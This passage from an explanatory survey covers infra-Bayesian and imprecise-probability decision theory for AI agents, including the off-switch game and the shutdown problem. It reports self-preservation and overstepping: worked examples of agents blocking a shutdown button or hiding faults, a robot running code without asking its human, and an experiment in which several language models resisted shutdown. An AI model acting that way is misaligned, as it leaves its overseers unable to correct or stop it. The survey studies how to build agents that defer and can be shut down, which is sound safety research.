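Bob loses because his hypothesis class leaves out what Omega does, so the example doesn't prove that Bayesians must lose to a predictor. To fix this, he needs a hypothesis that gets Omega's behavior roughly right, whereas Ingrid only has to leave Omega's choice open. She can do that even for an opponent far more complicated than herself. However, she gives up $0.05 a round if Omega is actually choosing at random.

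### Hypotheses with gaps

In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. The other bits can follow any pattern, including one that no program could compute. An infra-Bayesian can represent this as the set of all probability distributions that give those zeros probability 1. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over that set. Kosoy replied that the average would always make definite predictions about the other bits. All of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses are simple enough for it to compute, so the agent is certain that the world is that simple, which Kosoy called a dogmatic belief.

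A Bayesian who only has to predict the zeros can treat the other bits as coin tosses without predicting any worse. That assumption matters when the agent's rewards depend on those bits. If somebody who controls them offers a bet at odds that look slightly favorable, the Bayesian will accept and lose, as Bob did.

An infra-Bayesian agent can have many hypotheses with gaps, and a prior over them. It finds the worst case within each hypothesis and then averages these worst cases using the prior, so it isn't pessimistic about everything. Suppose the disk-cleaning agent gives 95 percent of its prior to a hypothesis under which somebody needs the folder with probability 0.1. It gives the other 5 percent to a hypothesis under which that probability could be anything. Deletion is worth 4 under the precise hypothesis and −50 in the worst case under the open one, so its overall value is

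0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 50 = 1.3,

and the agent deletes the folder. If the open hypothesis had 10 percent of the prior, deletion would be worth −1.4 and the agent would leave the folder alone. The designer still has to choose these weights.

Even a frightening hypothesis can't change which act is best if every act has the same worst case under it. One example is the hypothesis that a meteor might destroy the server whatever the agent does.

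### Keeping the value of what didn't happen

Kosoy acknowledges in the interview that an agent is not dynamically consistent if it updates every distribution in its set separately. It could avoid the problem by choosing a complete plan at the start and sticking to it. The infra-Bayesian update gives the same result one step at a time by keeping track of more than probabilities.

It uses affine measures, which Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, define as pairs (λμ, b). Here μ is a probability distribution over possible histories, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset, and neither λ nor b is negative. The affine measure gives a payoff function f the value

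λ × E_μ(f) + b,

where E_μ(f) is the expected value of f under μ. The agent's state of belief is a set of affine measures, and the lower expectation of f is the smallest value that any of them gives it. An ordinary credal set is the case where every λ is 1 and every b is 0.

When the agent learns that an event L has happened, it cuts each λμ down to the histories in L, without scaling it back up. It then adds the value of the histories that L rules out to the offset:

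new b = b + λ × E_μ(payoff outside L),

where the payoff counts as 0 for histories inside L. Finally, it shifts and rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 in every history has a lower expectation of 0, and a payoff of 1 in every history has a lower expectation of 1. If the set has only one member, the result is ordinary conditionalization.

The offset matters for the urn with 40 black balls and 80 red or yellow ones. The maximin agent had a ticket that paid $100 if the ball was yellow or matched its bet. It planned to bet on red but switched to black after hearing "not yellow". The table shows the infra-Bayesian update for the two extreme distributions, before rescaling.

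| Original chance of red | Weight left on black | Weight left on red | Offset from yellow | Bet on black | Bet on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 41.7 | 75.0 | 66.7 |
| 5/12 | 0.333 | 0.417 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 66.7 |

The lowest values are 58.3 for black and 66.7 for red, the same as before the news, so the agent keeps its plan. Rescaling turns them into 44.4 and 55.6 without changing their order.

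This works because a plan's value under any distribution is the sum of what it earns if the ball is yellow and what it earns if it isn't, and the worst distribution is the one with the lowest sum. Conditionalization drops the yellow part, so a different distribution can become the worst. The offset keeps that part, so the agent still compares the same sums.

With this update, the agent also has no reason to pay to avoid information. In Bradley and Steele's example with two urns, a maximin agent refused a good bet once it knew which urn the marble came from. An infra-Bayesian agent that planned to take the bet still values taking it at 1 and refusing it at −0.5 after learning which urn it was, so the information does no harm.

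However, the agent's state after the update depends on what it would have gained in histories that didn't happen. If the ticket had paid nothing for yellow, the offsets would have been zero, and the agent would have preferred black after the same news. Two agents with the same evidence but different goals can therefore end up in different states. A designer who inspected such an agent after an update couldn't separate its beliefs from its goals.

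### Learning to earn a guaranteed reward

An agent that assumes the worst might never learn anything useful. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) study when such an agent can learn. Their agent repeatedly takes an action and sees an outcome. Each hypothesis assigns each action a credal set of probability distributions over outcomes. The environment can use a different distribution from the set each round, depending on everything the agent has done so far.

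A hypothesis is true if the environment always stays within its sets. Its guaranteed value V is the highest lower expectation that any action has under it. The agent's regret after T rounds is

T × V − expected total reward.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some algorithm keeps regret after T rounds below a constant times T^p, with p less than 1, whichever hypothesis is true. The average regret per round then shrinks towards zero. If regret is √T, for example, the average is 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.001 after a million.

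This requires much less than ordinary realizability. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a robot that does household tasks around people. Fixed probabilities describe its own movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people. The robot only needs a hypothesis that puts correct limits on what the people do, not one that predicts their behavior. If several of its hypotheses are true, a successful learner gets about as much reward as the best of them guarantees, or more.

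For the disk-cleaning agent with the broken access log, a useful hypothesis might be that people need 20 percent of folders whatever the log shows, which could be true even though the log is broken. Under this hypothesis, the agent can guarantee itself a reward of 0 by leaving folders alone. The agent might also have the false hypothesis that quiet folders are safe to delete, but a successful learner would eventually stop relying on it because it would earn less than the hypothesis guaranteed. This only works if the agent sees the harm it does, because Appel and Kosoy's agent calculates its reward from its action and what it observes. A guarantee can also be worthless. If the only true hypothesis is that anything can happen, V is the lowest possible reward, which every agent is certain to get at least.

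Appel and Kosoy's learning method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor that reliably profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions conflict with it. Another bettor profits when the market predicts more reward than the agent gets. The total wealth is fixed, so no bettor can keep winning, and the market's predictions must eventually agree with every true hypothesis. The upper bound on the total error grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, much as it does for Bayesian updating.

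### Robust decision processes and the cost of computing

Planning for the worst environment is older than infra-Bayesianism. In a Markov decision process, the world moves between states with fixed probabilities that depend on the agent's action. A robust Markov decision process replaces each distribution with a set of distributions, and the agent plans for the worst one in the set.

According to Appel and Kosoy, most research on learning in robust decision processes assumes that each set contains every distribution within some distance of a central one, and that the agent trains in a world that follows the central distributions. These assumptions suit an engineer who has a good simulator and expects the real world to differ from it slightly, but not an agent that has to learn from the real world directly, so Appel and Kosoy drop both. For a world with finitely many states, they prove that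 regret over T repeated episodes can grow as slowly as √T, compared with T^(2/3) in the best earlier result. For a million episodes, these come to 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring the other factors in the bounds.

Aryal and colleagues add that robust decision processes typically assume an environment that doesn't depend on the agent's policy (its complete rule for choosing actions). Infra-Bayesian hypotheses can include predictors, such as Omega, which respond to the policy itself.

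These regret bounds concern how much experience an agent needs, and the algorithms behind them may be too slow to run. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proved an earlier √T bound for bandits, which are problems in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and learns from the results. It left open when a program could achieve such results efficiently. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) answers this for one special case. There, the possible arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the arm to the average outcome.

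Their algorithm keeps a region of plausible average outcomes. It plays one arm until the average result is too far outside that region, then enlarges the region and chooses again. It does this only about log T times. Its regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Kosoy and Pathak's own version had a regret of T^(2/3), which OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra improved to √T.

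Small changes make the problem NP-hard, such as letting the possible outcomes form a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or letting the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces). Finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. Exact Bayesian inference is also hard in general, so this isn't a reason to prefer Bayesian agents. But an agent in the physical world would face problems far outside the easy case.

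A more serious problem for safety is that Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm will sometimes try an arm that turns out to be terrible. The algorithm follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. It assumes the worst within its current estimate of what is possible, but that estimate starts out too favorable, and the algorithm corrects it by trying arms.

The regret bound allows a disastrous round because one round can add no more regret than the gap between the best and worst rewards, and the bound grows with that gap. An agent can therefore have low average regret over a million rounds even if it destroyed the only copy of a company's legal records in round three. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is designed to avoid such first-time disasters, but their proof requires the true world to be in the agent's hypothesis class. Appel and Kosoy weaken that requirement but do not rule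 out such disasters.

### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working infra-Bayesian learning agent, for small problems in which every round presents the same choice. As a check, they gave it a single affine measure, and it behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent in four ordinary bandit problems.

The main experiment has two arms that give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world may be safe or risky. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm is better, but none to whether the world is risky. Regret here is how much less reward the agent gets than the best policy for the true world would.

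| Risky worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for "risky" | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for "risky" | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for "risky" | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agents in the table are greedy, meaning they always pull the arm with the higher expected reward. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts on it, barely helped the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior, which still had a catastrophe rate of 64.5 percent.

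How wrong does the prior have to be? The regret figures imply that each pull of the trapped arm has a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and that each run lasts 100 rounds. If a Bayesian gives probability q to a risky world, the better arm is worth

0.7 − q × 0.01 × 1,000 = 0.7 − 10q.

The other arm is worth 0.3, so a greedy Bayesian avoids the trap if q is above 0.04. A designer who had no idea whether the world was risky and set q to 0.5 would have got an agent as cautious as the infra-Bayesian one. The 65 percent catastrophe rate came from an agent that gave a 1 percent probability to something that was true 99 percent of the time.

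In the mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent learns which arm is better but pulls the other one, so it avoids the only arm that could show whether the world is safe. The medians make this look worse than it is because they leave out rare disasters. But when 1 percent of worlds are risky, always pulling the better arm still has a lower average regret (9.6) than always pulling the worse arm (39.6). Always pulling the worse arm is better on average only when more than 4 percent of worlds are risky.

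In this experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent acts like a Bayesian whose prior for "risky" is above 4 percent, so it does well or badly in the same worlds as that Bayesian. The designer doesn't have to choose that prior, but still has to think of the trap and include it.

### When the agent never learns

In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the first arm's chance of paying 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's is between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown process can change both chances every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, even if the first keeps doing better. This guarantees it an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues consider the agent's choice correct because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then lower its chance of paying once the agent chose it.

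In this test, the infra-Bayesian agent had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents, but each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of chances. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the allowed range would also pull the second arm.

If the first arm pays 0.7 on average and the second pays 0.4, the infra-Bayesian agent earns 0.3 less per round than it could, or 300 less over 1,000 rounds. Aryal and colleagues list regret that grows in proportion to time as a limitation of their work. But by Appel and Kosoy's definition the agent has no regret, because its only hypothesis guarantees 0.4 and it earns 0.4. The designer could add a hypothesis that the first arm always has at least a 0.6 chance of paying. If that were true, an algorithm with Appel and Kosoy's guarantee would learn to earn about 0.6 or more. The agent fails to learn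 in this test because it has only one hypothesis, and a very loose one.

### Predictors that read the agent's policy

Aryal and colleagues also tested their agent on Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1. An opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take the opaque box or both boxes. If the predictor is right with probability α, the two policies are worth

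one box: 10α

both boxes: 11 − 10α.

Taking one box is better if the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55, and the agent chose correctly both above and below that threshold. But it already knew the payoffs and α, so it had nothing to learn. It succeeded because it compared whole policies, and a Bayesian agent that compared whole policies using the same model would make the same choices.

The offset matters more in counterfactual mugging, a problem Kosoy describes in the interview. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If tails, Omega pays the agent $1 million, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. An agent that conditionalizes on heads sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the value of the tails branch in its offset, so it pays. Kosoy presents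 this as a formal version of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it had any evidence.

### AIXI as a pessimist

Some hypotheses of the universal agent AIXI leave some probability unassigned. Wyeth and Hutter turn each of these hypotheses into a credal set, which contains every full distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the hypothesis does. The missing probability can therefore go to any continuation of the history. The Choquet integral gives the lowest expected utility over this credal set.

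If the possible rewards include 0 and are never negative, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, which AIXI values the same as death. The ordinary AIXI agent can therefore be seen as a maximin agent, although it wasn't designed as one. For a wider class of utility functions, this reading lets a program approximate a policy's value ever more closely from below, given suitable hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter note that this doesn't directly improve the known results on approximating AIXI, and that reading the missing probability as ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

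Defenders of infra-Bayesianism justify pessimism by the guarantee it provides. If a hypothesis is true, an agent that plans for the worst environment it allows will get at least the value calculated for that hypothesis, whereas planning for the best environment guarantees nothing. Critics worry that an agent will treat anything it can't predict as an enemy, for example by destroying a faulty computer in case it is running a hostile program. The defenders reply that the agent's prior also includes narrower hypotheses, under which the computer is merely faulty. Whether this reply succeeds depends on the weights in the prior. The disk-cleaning agent, for example, makes different decisions at weights of 5 and 10 percent.

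Pessimism can make an agent less careful. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent gets a reward of 1 each time it takes the safe action. The dangerous action gives a reward of 2, but each time there is a 50 percent chance that the interaction ends before the agent receives it. The first step's reward is multiplied by one half, and the multiplier halves with each later step. Always taking the safe action is therefore worth 1. If the end of the interaction means death, always taking the dangerous action is worth 2/3, so the agent chooses the safe action.

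If the end instead means ignorance, the agent assumes the worst continuation it can conceive of. The lowest reward in this environment is 1, so the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 forever. Always taking the dangerous action then has a value of 4/3, and the pessimistic agent chooses it.

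## Deferring to humans and accepting shutdown

The best-known argument that an AI agent would let people switch it off assumes that the agent has ordinary Bayesian uncertainty about what those people want. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this argument in 2017 with the off-switch game. Critics doubt that it applies to real agents, including agents with imprecise beliefs.

### The off-switch game

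A robot with a plan has three options. It can carry out the plan immediately without consulting the human, do nothing, or propose the plan and let the human approve it or switch the robot off. The robot's only goal is to maximize the human's utility, but it doesn't know exactly what the human wants.

Neth explains the game with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped create it. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to 60, and Rob considers all these values equally likely. Booking at once is therefore worth 10 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice likes the hotel and approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average, so Rob asks.

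The same reasoning works for any plan. If U is the plan's value to the human, and the human approves exactly when U is at least 0, asking is worth the average of max(U, 0), and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Asking is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad, even if the robot is confident. For example, if the hotel's value is uniformly distributed from −10 to 90, Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice will like it. Booking has an expected value of 40 and asking has an expected value of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so Rob still asks.

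Rob has this incentive because Alice's answer depends on what is good for her. If she answered by tossing a coin, asking about the first hotel would be worth only 5, half the value of booking it.

### Neth's two objections

Neth's first objection is that an agent may not value learning. Good's theorem doesn't cover agents with imprecise probabilities, so such an agent might not want to find out what Alice prefers.

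The second objection is that Alice's answer may be wrong. Rob could mishear her, or she could be lying, perhaps even to herself. Suppose her answer is wrong with probability ε, whether or not she likes the hotel. In the second example, the hotel is worth 45 on average if she likes it and −5 if she doesn't, so asking is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

If ε is above about 1.2 percent, this is less than 40 and Rob books without asking. The more confident Rob is, the lower the error rate needed to stop it asking. If it were 99 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel, with the same average values, just over 0.1 percent would be enough.

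Rob may still be willing to hear Alice's answer. With an error rate of 2 percent, hearing it and then choosing freely is worth 40, the same as booking the hotel at once, because Rob would book even if she said no. Deferring is worth less because it commits Rob to doing what she says.

Neth accepts that Rob is right not to defer to somebody who makes mistakes, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and specifying a good prior over what they want may be just as hard. Neth gives the example of an AI system that is confident in a plan that would stop climate change but also turn the sky orange forever. Designers could make the system assume that people never send misleading signals, but it would then do badly at tasks that require a realistic view of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

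### Which kind of imprecision helps

The first objection fails in the original game. Asking a perfectly informed, rational human gives max(U, 0), which is at least as good as booking or doing nothing, whatever the hotel is worth. So asking is at least as good under every distribution in a credal set. Suppose Rob knows only that the chance of Alice liking the first hotel is between 0.2 and 0.6. Booking then has an expected value between −10 and 10, and asking has one between 6 and 18. Rob should ask under maximin, maximality and E-admissibility.

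This treats "ask and do what she says" as a single act. Rob would do equally well if he heard the answer and then chose, because a reliable "yes" means the hotel is worth booking under every distribution.

The objection does apply when Rob doesn't know how reliable Alice is. Suppose Rob gives the first hotel a precise 60 percent chance of pleasing her, but her error rate could be anything from 0 to 1. As with the anonymous message about a folder, a maximin Rob would refuse to book after hearing either answer, so it would give up as much as 10 to avoid hearing her. Treating the question as a single act doesn't help, because asking could be worth as little as −8.

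Even a narrow range of error rates can matter. The next table again uses the hotel that is worth 45 on average if Alice likes it and −5 if she doesn't.

| Chance that Alice likes it | Her error rate | Lowest value of booking | Lowest value of asking | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 40 | 40.09 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0–2% | 40 | 39.68 | Book |
| 0.5–0.9 | 0–2% | 20 | 22 | Ask |
| 0.5–0.9 | 0–20% | 20 | 17.5 | Book |
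| 0–0.9 | 0–2% | −5 | −0.1 | Do nothing |

A maximin agent is more willing to defer when its beliefs about what Alice wants are imprecise, because the worst case for booking is that she dislikes the hotel. It is less willing when its beliefs about her reliability are imprecise, because the worst case for asking is that she gives the wrong answer. A designer who wants deference should therefore allow a wide range of beliefs about people's wishes and a narrow one about their error rates. If the range for wishes is too wide, as in the last row, the agent does nothing instead of asking.

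A Bayesian can get the same benefit by being less confident. If Rob gave the hotel a 70 percent chance of pleasing Alice, it would ask as long as her error rate was below about 4.5 percent. So Rob asks because it is unsure what Alice wants, and a precise probability can express that doubt. Maximality's more distinctive advantage is that it requires asking in the first row and permits it in all the others, so a designer could instruct the agent to ask whenever its decision rule permits.

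### When the robot has private information

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files with a robot's help. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The robot knows whether the deletion code is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

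| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the robot always waits for permission, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which has an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the robot instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best robot therefore sometimes bypasses the human, even though the human is perfectly rational and the robot shares the human's goals exactly.

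Imprecise beliefs wouldn't make the robot ask in this case. Given the human's policy, running legacy code is better than asking if the version is 1.0 and just as good if it is 2.0, so it is at least as good under every distribution. The same reasoning made Rob ask Alice. A maximin robot might do nothing if some of its distributions made version 2.0 likely enough, but it would still have no reason to ask.

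Communication can restore deference. If the robot could tell the human which kind of code it had, the human could make the right decision every time, for an average payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the robot can pass on everything it observes, or if its observations add nothing to the human's. But partial improvements in information or communication can make the robot defer less. In a variant with three versions, the best robot always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number, but runs one of the two kinds of code without asking if the human sees the full number. In other examples, letting the robot send more messages has the same effect.

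These results concern the best joint policy, but a designer could accept a lower payoff to keep the human in control. In the first example, having the robot always wait lowers the payoff by 0.75 per decision.

### Fallible humans and forced choices

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) changes the game so that the robot has to learn what the human wants. The human sends the robot a list of past choices, and the robot infers a utility function from them. The robot then considers a new option and can impose it, leave things as they are, or let the human decide. A fallible human's choices are partly random, with mistakes more likely when two options are close in value.

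| | Robot certain of the human's utility | Robot uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Rational human | Deferring ties for best | Deferring is always optimal |
| Fallible human | Deferring is never optimal | Deferring is sometimes optimal |

A robot that is certain of an action's value has nothing to learn about it from a fallible human. If Rob were sure that a booking was worth 10, and Alice answered correctly 95 percent of the time, asking her would be worth 9.5, less than booking without asking. Uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to fallible people, but Neth's example shows that it isn't sufficient.

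Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't build robots that make only point predictions of what people want. In 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences to learn from, a robot with a single best estimate never deferred. Robots that used one of three approximations to the Bayesian posterior did defer, and they made similar decisions. This partly addresses Neth's worry that exact conditionalization is too hard to compute, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Benavoli and colleagues consider it an open problem what an agent will do if it might not update by Bayes' rule.

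Their model also shows that deference is fragile when asking has a downside. A robot that is certain then never defers, even to a rational human, and an uncertain robot may stop deferring if the downside is large enough. In Neth's second example, asking a perfectly reliable Alice gains only 0.5, so Rob would stop asking if her annoyance at each question outweighed that gain.

Their next result concerns incomplete preferences. Suppose Alice cares about both price and comfort. One hotel scores 8 for price and 2 for comfort, and another scores 3 and 9. If she has no fixed way to trade these off, neither hotel is better. But if Rob forces her to choose, she has to weigh the two scores, and the weights may vary from day to day. With equal weights she picks the second hotel, and with a weight of 0.65 on price she picks the first.

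These reversals look like mistakes to Rob. Benavoli and colleagues proved that, under a model of this kind, a fully rational human looks almost exactly like a fallible one, and her choices look noisier where the trade-off is sharper. A robot that is certain about her utility will then never defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues also point out that developers usually align language models by asking people which of two answers is better, without letting them say that the answers are incomparable.

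The remedy is to let people say so and have the robot learn several utility functions instead of one. No other option is then better than deferring to a rational human on every utility function. This doesn't guarantee that deferring is the best option. It only permits the robot to defer, much as maximality permits an agent to accept free information, and a designer would still have to tell the robot to do so.

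Neth suggests that designers may want imprecise probabilities for agents that have too little information to justify precise ones. Benavoli and colleagues reply that this confuses imprecise learning with imprecise preferences. In one demonstration, a simulated human had two hidden utility functions. The robot had a single probability distribution over pairs of utility functions, and ordinary Bayesian updating on 100 choices recovered both functions, up to a change of scale. Their argument is therefore a reason to use a richer model of what people want, but not to change the updating rule. It also doesn't resolve Neth's point about priors, because a robot with a badly chosen prior over these utility functions could still become too confident to ask.

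### Thornley's theorems

In the off-switch game, the robot cares only about what the human wants. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers agents with goals of their own. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists the six assumptions behind the first theorem:

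1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive.
3. It prefers a higher chance of a better result.
4. It doesn't mind if probability shifts between results that it considers equally good.
5. It plans by predicting its later choices and working backwards.
6. It doesn't care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

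Such an agent will try to prevent a button press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and being shut down at 4. The chance of a press is 0.5 if it leaves the button alone, 0.1 if it blocks the button and 0.9 if it presses the button itself. The expected value is 7 for leaving the button alone, 9.4 for blocking it and 4.6 for pressing it, so the agent blocks the button. With imprecise probabilities, maximin and maximality also favor blocking if it lowers the chance of a press under every distribution in the agent's credal set.

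The second theorem is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences. The third, in *The Shutdown Problem*, is that more patient agents will sacrifice more utility to manipulate the button. Suppose an agent gains 1 unit of utility for every step it stays on, and blocking the button cuts the chance of an immediate shutdown by 0.4. If each step is worth 0.9 times as much as the one before, staying on is worth 10 units, and the agent will sacrifice up to 4 to block the button. If the factor is 0.99, staying on is worth 100 units, and the agent will sacrifice up to 40.

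Thorstad objects that the first theorem concerns agents that nobody has asked to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. A shutdown request is also evidence that the agent's plan is bad. Suppose an agent gives a 1 percent probability to its plan being disastrous, and expects people to request a shutdown 90 percent of the time if the plan is disastrous and 1 percent of the time if it isn't. A request raises the probability of disaster to about 48 percent, and many agents would then want to stop.

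This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness. If the agent thinks that, when nothing is wrong, people still request a shutdown 20 percent of the time, the probability of disaster rises only to about 4 percent. Thorstad also relies on the agent caring about human preferences. He argues that an agent can fall well short of doing everything people want and still care enough not to cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. That seems plausible, but it depends on the agent's goals, which no theory of uncertainty can guarantee.

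### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose building obedience into the agent's preferences. In their model, the agent's utility is the sum of a part for its task and a part for shutdown. They prove that such an agent can be reliably obedient only if the shutdown part depends on the human's command. The agent should value shutting down if the human has ordered it to, and staying on if not.

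A finite bonus for obeying humans can't guarantee that an agent will obey, because the gains from disobeying across enough tasks will outweigh it. For example, a bonus of 100 is too small if the agent can gain 30 from each of four tasks by ignoring a command. With an infinite bonus, an obedient agent could no longer tell a good way of doing its task from a bad one, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 3.

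Their solution is a lexicographic utility, which ranks outcomes on ordered levels. No gain at a lower level outweighs a loss at a higher one. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey the command, and considers the task only to break ties. Obeying with a task value of 3 is better than disobeying with a task value of a million, but worse than obeying with a task value of 5.

They recommend building in the top level, because an agent may fail to learn it from examples. If the training data don't record whether the human had ordered a shutdown, the agent will learn to prefer whichever was more common, shutting down or staying on.

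An instruction in words can imitate this priority, but current evidence suggests it is less reliable. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown 88 to 95 percent of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. When the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2 percent of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

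Lexicographic priority is harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot whose highest-priority rule is never to kill anybody. It could refuse to drive to get coffee, because every drive carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider a shutdown command easier to handle because its meaning is clear and people can prepare for its effects, as when a pilot takes over from an autopilot.

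Even a clear command can arrive garbled. Their top level gives the same value to shutting down when ordered to and staying on when not. An agent that averaged this value over its uncertainty would do whatever the human had more probably ordered, so it would keep working despite a 40 percent chance that a garbled message was a shutdown command. A designer could fix this by giving a higher value to obeying a shutdown command than to staying on when there was none.

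The model also takes the command as given. An agent might obey any order to shut down but get more done if nobody gives one. It could then still have a reason to stop people from giving the order, for example by hiding a fault. Thornley's second requirement rules this out, and giving lexicographic priority to obeying commands isn't enough to meet that requirement.

Lexicographic utilities are similar to ranks if each step in rank stands for an infinitely large factor in probability, so that no number of possibilities at rank 1 adds up to one at rank 0. But lexicographic levels measure importance rather than belief, and they can have the opposite effect on an agent. Ranks let an agent disregard possibilities that it firmly disbelieves, whereas with a lexicographic utility, even a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of obeying a command outweighs everything at the lower level. An agent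 can combine this utility with ordinary probabilities, so giving shutdown priority doesn't require ranking theory. If it used infinitely large steps for both belief and importance, it would need another rule to decide when infinite importance outweighs infinite improbability.

### Agents that don't compare long and short lives

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) uses incomplete preferences in a different way. It proposes training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. Such an agent compares two possible futures only if it runs for the same length of time in both. It is undecided, rather than indifferent, between futures of different lengths.

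Thornley proves that POST and some other conditions imply a property called Neutrality+, under which the agent roughly ignores how its actions change the probabilities of running for different lengths of time. In the earlier example, the agent blocked the button because that raised its chance of staying on. An agent with Neutrality+ gives no weight to that increase. If blocking the button lowered its utility by 1 unit however long it ran, it wouldn't block it.

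In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained agents towards this pattern with a reward that penalized them for repeatedly choosing futures of the same length. The agents learned to choose at random between lengths. Thorstad reports that they did this almost perfectly in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button to keep the game going. They also collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

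Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this measure leaves out what an agent loses by not always choosing the better game length. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and gets 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time gets 50.5 on average, yet it scores perfectly because the measure compares each game only with the best game of the same length. The loss grows without limit as the number of coins in the long game increases. Thorstad doubts that this loss is worth accepting without stronger evidence that agents would resist shutdown when a catastrophe was at stake.

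## Neural networks and language models that report imprecise beliefs

The disk-cleaning agent keeps its beliefs as numbers that a designer can read. Most AI agents today are instead built on language models, neural networks that output a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word). That output contains no credal set or mass function for whether somebody needs a folder, and the network doesn't have to update by conditionalizing. A designer who wants one of these formalisms has to build it into the network's outputs, its training or the software around it. Most research so far has done this for image classifiers, which only sort pictures into a fixed list of classes.

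### How a network can output a credal set

The simplest method starts with an ensemble, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. If five networks give probabilities of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40 that somebody needs a folder, a conventional ensemble averages these to 0.22, while a credal one reports the range from 0.10 to 0.40. *Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses a variant that stops training some members early, so they fit the data less closely. This widens the set and makes it contain the true distribution more often.

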